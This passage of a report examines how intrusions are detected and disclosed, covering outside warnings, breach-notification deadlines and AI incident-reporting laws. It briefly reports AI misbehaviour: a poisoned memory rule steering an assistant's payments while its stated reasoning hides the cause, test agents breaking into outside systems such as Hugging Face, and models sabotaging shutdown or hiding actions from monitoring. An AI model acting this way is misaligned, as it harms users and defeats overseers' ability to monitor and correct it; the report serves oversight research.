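Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal a harmful plan that the action alone would not. But the text may not reflect what caused the action. The assistant in the example might write that it is "using the usual reimbursement partner", which sounds routine and doesn't mention the planted rule. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who consider monitoring this reasoning promising but say more work is needed on how to do it well.

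Investigators can test the suspected cause directly if they have the other records. They restore the prompt, memory and model version from day 40, then run the task again with and without the suspect rule in memory. Because a model can give different answers to the same request, they have to repeat the task many times under each condition. If the assistant names Harbor Clearing in 9 of 20 runs with the rule and in none of 20 without it, the rule is very probably the cause, whatever explanation the assistant gave for its choice. Investigators can no longer run this test once the provider has withdrawn that version of the model.

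## Outside warnings and disclosure rules

Logging and threat hunting shorten dwell time only when an organization examines its own systems, and many victims learn of an intrusion from someone else. Police may find a list of victims on a criminal group's seized server. A security firm monitoring an attacker's control server may see another organization's network contacting it. Sometimes a supplier calls to ask about a strange email.

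In Mandiant's cases, the share of victims who learned of an intrusion from outsiders was 94% in 2011, 38% in 2017, 63% in 2022 and 48% in 2025. FireEye Mandiant's *M-Trends 2020* (2020) suggests that the rise from 41% in 2018 to 53% in 2019 came from more warnings by police and security vendors and from changes in disclosure norms and compliance rules. The report calls worse detection by victims an unlikely cause, because victims who found intrusions themselves were doing so faster.

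These percentages include ransom notes, which are not really warnings. If these are excluded, outsiders alerted 43% of victims in 2024 and 34% in 2025. Mandiant put the 2025 figure for ransomware cases at only 15%, since the attacker usually announced the attack first or the victim noticed it. Together, the two 2025 figures imply about 37% for all other cases.

### Do outside warnings come late?

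*M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) reports a median dwell time for 2024 intrusions of 26 days when an outside organization gave the warning and 10 days when the affected organization found the intrusion itself. This difference does not necessarily mean that outsiders are slow.

A simple model shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose an organization's staff would take 30 days on average to notice an intrusion, an outsider would take 60, and each has a constant chance of noticing on any given day. Whoever notices first ends the dwell time, so the mean is

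1/(1/30 + 1/60) = 20 days

The outsider comes first in a third of cases. Those cases also last 20 days on average, because when each party's chance of ending the wait is constant over time, the length of the wait doesn't depend on who ends it. Without the outsider, the mean would be 30 days.

Real intrusions with an outside warning last longer than those without one, so the two groups probably contain different kinds of intrusion. Outsiders mostly warn victims about intrusions that the victims were bad at finding, and those would have lasted even longer without the warning.

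Some warnings also concern intruders who have already left. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the median dwell time in 2019 was 301 days for externally reported cases and 23 days for cases that organizations found themselves. FireEye Mandiant notes that many of the long cases were remnants of old attacks. If an intruder was active from January to March 2017 and the police notified the victim in January 2019, the dwell time measured to detection is two years, even though the intruder was present for only two months.

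Outside warnings can be quick too. FireEye Mandiant examined the 2019 cases in the Americas that had lasted 14 days or less. Of these, 43% were disruptive attacks such as ransomware, 30% were detected internally, and 27% were detected through what the company calls "very efficient external notifications".

### Warnings before ransomware strikes

Ransomware crews need some time between breaking in and encrypting files, and CISA tries to warn victims during that interval. The agency gets tips from security researchers, infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies. CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) reports more than 60 warnings between January and late March 2023. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports more than 1,200 for the whole of 2023, including over 150 to US healthcare organizations. CISA shared 294 of that year's warnings with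 27 partner countries. It sent over 2,100 warnings in 2024.

In *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, DeGrazia reports more than 4,300 warnings since late 2022 and $9 billion in damage potentially prevented, or about $2.1 million per warning. The savings are only potential because a warning prevents nothing if the recipient ignores it or the attacker would have failed anyway. The count also doesn't show how many recipients found an intruder, or how long the intruder had been there.

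Successful warnings could slightly raise published median dwell times. A company that hears from CISA on the second day and removes the intruder itself may never call Mandiant. Without the warning, the intrusion might have become a five-day ransomware case in Mandiant's data. Five days is below the median, and losing such cases tends to raise it.

The program depended heavily on one person. Patel, in *CISA's Ransomware Early Warning Program Lost Its Architect*, reports that David Stern, who led it, resigned in December 2025 rather than accept a forced transfer to another agency, and that 40% of CISA's posts were vacant. Patel was writing advice for businesses and may have had reason to stress the danger, but any warning service that relies on personal contacts could lose a key person in the same way.

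### What starts each deadline

Disclosure laws require organizations to tell regulators, customers or investors about an intrusion. They don't limit dwell time, because their deadlines start only once the organization has detected the intrusion.

Suppose an intruder enters a company's network on January 5, 2026, and the staff recognize the intrusion 252 days later, on Monday, September 14. The stolen files contain personal data. On Friday, September 18, the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The table shows when the company would have to report if each rule applied to it.

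| Rule | What starts the deadline | Time allowed | Due in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours | September 17 |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a month for the final report | September 15 and 17, October 17 |
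| US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule | The company's finding that the incident is material | Four business days | September 24 |
| California's breach law | Discovery of the breach or notification of it | 30 days | October 14 |
| CIRCIA, as CISA proposed it | Reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours | September 17, if it were in force |

These dates don't depend on when the intruder entered, so they would be the same if the intruder had entered on September 7 and stayed for a week. A company could fail to notice an intruder for ten years and still comply with every rule in the table.

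All 50 US states have breach notification laws. Some set a deadline in days after discovery, while others only forbid unreasonable delay. California requires the notice to include the date of the breach, or an estimate, if the company can determine it. Washington State requires the dates of both the breach and its discovery, if known, which is enough to calculate a dwell time.

The European rules are less helpful for measuring time to detection. A GDPR breach notification must describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response, but not the date the breach began. NIS2's final report must cover the incident's severity, likely cause and countermeasures. The US securities rule requires companies to disclose the material aspects of an incident's "timing", but not separate dates for onset and discovery.

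#### CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) could produce much better data. It became law in 2022, but its reporting requirement still needs a final rule. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline and sent the rule to the White House on October 1, 2026. It was still pending on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, though other organizations can report voluntarily. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the final text isn't public and may differ from the proposal.

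The proposed version, in CISA (2024), asks for nearly everything a dwell time calculation needs. As far as the information is available, a company would have to report:

- the date the incident began and the date someone detected it
- the suspected duration of any unauthorized access before detection
- the security measures that led to detection
- any notifications it received from law enforcement

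The last two items would often reveal how the problem was discovered. But there is no specific question about warnings from security firms or customers, so cases discovered that way might be hard to distinguish from internal detection.

The deadline would start at "reasonable belief", so a company could delay it by taking longer to decide. Mondaq's *Proposed Rule Issued To Implement Cyber Incident Reporting For Critical Infrastructure Act* quotes CISA's expectation that the preliminary analysis should take "hours, not days" and that technical experts, not executives, should normally reach the conclusion.

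The proposal would also require companies to preserve relevant logs after an incident. This would help later investigations, but it couldn't recover records that expired before anyone noticed the intruder. The rule also wouldn't solve the problem of truncated cases. CISA acknowledges that it would need to know about an unreported event before it could identify the company that failed to report it.

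Cost is a weak argument against asking for dates. CISA's main estimate of the rule's cost to industry is $1.4 billion over ten years, and only about 5% of that is for filling in the reports. About 73% is for reading and understanding the rule, because some 12.9 million organizations might look at it.

### How disclosure rules might shorten or lengthen dwell time

A deadline that starts at detection can still affect what a company does before then. A company that expects lawsuits and bad publicity after a breach has a reason to prevent breaches and to find them while they are small. It also has a reason to keep good logs because, as Mandiant points out, an organization that can't prove what an intruder took may have to assume and disclose the worst case.

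Reports can also help other victims. If an intruder enters ten companies on the same day and one of them publishes the intruder's address on day 12, the other nine can search their logs for it that afternoon. Mascellino quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection." A 2015 US law encourages companies to share such information by shielding them from some legal risks when they do. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that associations of infrastructure operators want Congress to renew the law for ten years.

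However, a duty to disclose intrusions that applies only once a company knows about them can make finding them more expensive. Consider a company with a 10% chance of having a hidden intruder. A threat hunt costs $50,000 and would certainly find any intruder, limiting the damage to $200,000. If there is an intruder and the company doesn't hunt, there is a 40% chance that the intrusion will surface later, after $2.2 million in damage, and a 60% chance that the company will never hear of it or pay for it. Disclosing an intrusion costs $800,000, whether the company learns of it early or late.

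| Rule | Expected cost with the hunt | Expected cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | $70,000 | $88,000 |
| Duty to disclose | $150,000 | $120,000 |
| Duty to disclose, plus a $1 million penalty if the company should have found the intrusion sooner | $150,000 | $160,000 |

With these numbers, the duty to disclose makes it cheaper for the company not to look, but the penalty for inadequate monitoring makes looking cheaper. Different numbers could give the opposite result, so the example shows only that a duty to disclose can, in principle, discourage looking. The customers whose data the intruder copied bear much of the cost that the company avoids.

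Regulators have partly addressed slow detection. GDPR requires appropriate security, and under its preamble, organizations should have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has taken place. The US securities rule requires companies to decide whether an intrusion is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it, but doesn't require them to discover it.

### Evidence on breach laws

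The best-known study of breach laws, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), measured identity theft instead of dwell time. US states adopted their laws in different years, so the study compared changes in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that hadn't. Using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, it estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

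This design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because national trends affect both groups of states. It still has two weaknesses. Large companies have customers everywhere, so California's law may have led them to notify people in states without a law, which would make the measured effect too small. People who learn of a breach may also become more likely to report identity theft.

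Customers who receive a notice can freeze their credit or change their passwords, which reduces identity theft even if the intruder had been in the network for a year. So even a perfectly measured reduction in identity theft wouldn't show that companies detected intruders sooner.

GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is another possible test. The table gives Mandiant's regional medians, in days, for the years around that date.

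| Region | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 175 | 177 | 54 | 66 |
| Americas | 75.5 | 71 | 60 | 17 |
| Asia-Pacific | 498 | 204 | 54 | 76 |

The median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell by 69% between 2018 and 2019, but the Asia-Pacific median fell by 74% in the same period. Part of the Asia-Pacific fall came from ransomware. Without those cases, FireEye Mandiant puts the 2019 Asia-Pacific median at 94 days, which is still 54% lower than the year before. The Europe, Middle East and Africa region also includes many countries outside the EU. An effect of GDPR would be hard to find in these figures, even if there was one.

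FireEye Mandiant suggests that GDPR had earlier raised dwell time in the region, because companies preparing for it paid more attention to security and uncovered old compromises. There is some support for this in the median for cases that organizations found themselves, which rose from 24.5 days in 2017 to 61 in 2018. But the large rise in the overall median, from 106 days to 175, came a year earlier, and changes of this size could occur by chance given the small number of cases in one region.

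Disclosure laws plausibly shorten dwell time, but there is very little evidence that they do. The California breach reports described by UNSW BusinessThink are discouraging, since reporting took longer in 2021 than in 2012 even though the state had a breach law throughout. But the reporting time includes delays in both detection and disclosure, so it can't show whether the law shortened dwell time.

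### Reporting rules for AI incidents

Several laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents, with deadlines that start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet a separate duty to report. In the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models.

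| Rule | What starts the deadline | Time allowed | Status | Dates a report must include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or the organization using the system becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Original start date August 2, 2026 | None listed in the article |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Start and end of the incident, or the best estimates |
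| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 | Date of the incident |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Date of the incident |

The start date for Article 73 has been in doubt since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing most of the obligations for high-risk systems. The code of practice is voluntary, but the reporting duty behind it has been mandatory since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

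None of the four rules specifically requires the developer to say who noticed the incident, and only the code explicitly calls for a start date. A regulator could still estimate dwell time under SB 53, because the developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident is dated March 1 and the developer meets the deadline with a report on June 20, it discovered the incident between June 5 and June 20, so the dwell time was 96 to 111 days.

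This works only if "date of the incident" means the onset. For a misaligned tendency, a developer could reasonably enter the date of the training run, the first harmful act or the harm itself. An incident form for AI agents should therefore have separate fields for when the fault was planted or arose, when the first harmful act occurred and when the fault was recognized, followed by a field for the source of the first warning.

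The thresholds are a bigger obstacle than the forms. SB 53 covers loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An assistant that sends a reimbursement to Harbor Clearing meets neither condition. Article 73 likewise requires serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights, so a fault that an audit removes before the agent acts on it would never appear in the reports. The limits make sense for a regulator with a small staff, but they would leave out most of the cases a study of dwell time needs.

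Older breach laws fill some of the gap. When postmark-mcp copied a company's emails to a stranger, GDPR's 72-hour deadline could have started once the company knew, if the emails contained personal data. CIRCIA's proposed questions about when an incident began and when someone detected it would also apply to an agent. But a company might leave the question about the duration of "unauthorized access" blank, because a misaligned agent can do harm with access that its owner gave it.

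#### The exemption for tests

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models on government orders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the events these developers would have to report: at least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a loss-of-control scenario, and a model hiding its capabilities or actions from monitoring.

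The last of these comes close to latent misalignment, but developers would have to report such events only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." An exemption makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, and a regulator that received a report every time they succeeded would soon stop reading the reports.

The exemption is ambiguous when an agent affects systems outside its test. OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face, and so were the Claude models when they reached real systems. If the exemption covers everything an agent does during a test, none of these cases would be reportable on any of the listed grounds. If it covers only events that stay inside the test environment, they could be reportable, provided they met one of the thresholds. The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed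 the intrusion, so its drafters presumably didn't have that case in mind. A clause ending the exemption once an agent affects a system outside the test would remove the ambiguity.

SB 53 has a narrower exception, which covers only deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. An agent that deceived its developer during a test of something else could still fall under the law.

### Databases, other developers and outside researchers

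Voluntary reports can cover incidents below the legal thresholds. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone and links each incident to published accounts. The OECD's incident monitor finds cases by searching news articles automatically.

Such collections are useful for learning what goes wrong, but their dates are poorly suited to measuring time to detection. The interval from an incident to the first article about it includes the time the company took to disclose it and the time a journalist took to write it up. For the agents' posts on DseWiki, news dates would give a detection time of about three months, although a moderator noticed the posts after nine days. Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared incident information among the problems that affect every kind of AI monitoring.

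Developers can also warn one another. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Testers from another company may look for faults that a model's own developer hasn't thought of. But they test only the model, so they can't find a poisoned entry in a customer's memory store.

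A public disclosure can also prompt another developer to search its own records, as OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face did at Anthropic.

Independent researchers have caught some faults that the responsible company missed or hadn't made public, including the Postmark theft and the extent of the agents' probing of Hugging Face in May. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue that these researchers lack the support that software security researchers have. They propose a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send a report to every company the flaw affects. The last proposal matters most for dwell time when many companies use the same model or tool, since a flaw found at one company can go undetected at the others until someone tells them.

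An outside warning counts as detection only once a responsible person recognizes what it means. The first complaints about Claude's routing error in August 2025, for example, didn't lead to an investigation until late that month. A company that records both when the first relevant complaint arrived and when its staff understood it can tell whether it needs more outside warnings or better ways of reading the ones it gets.
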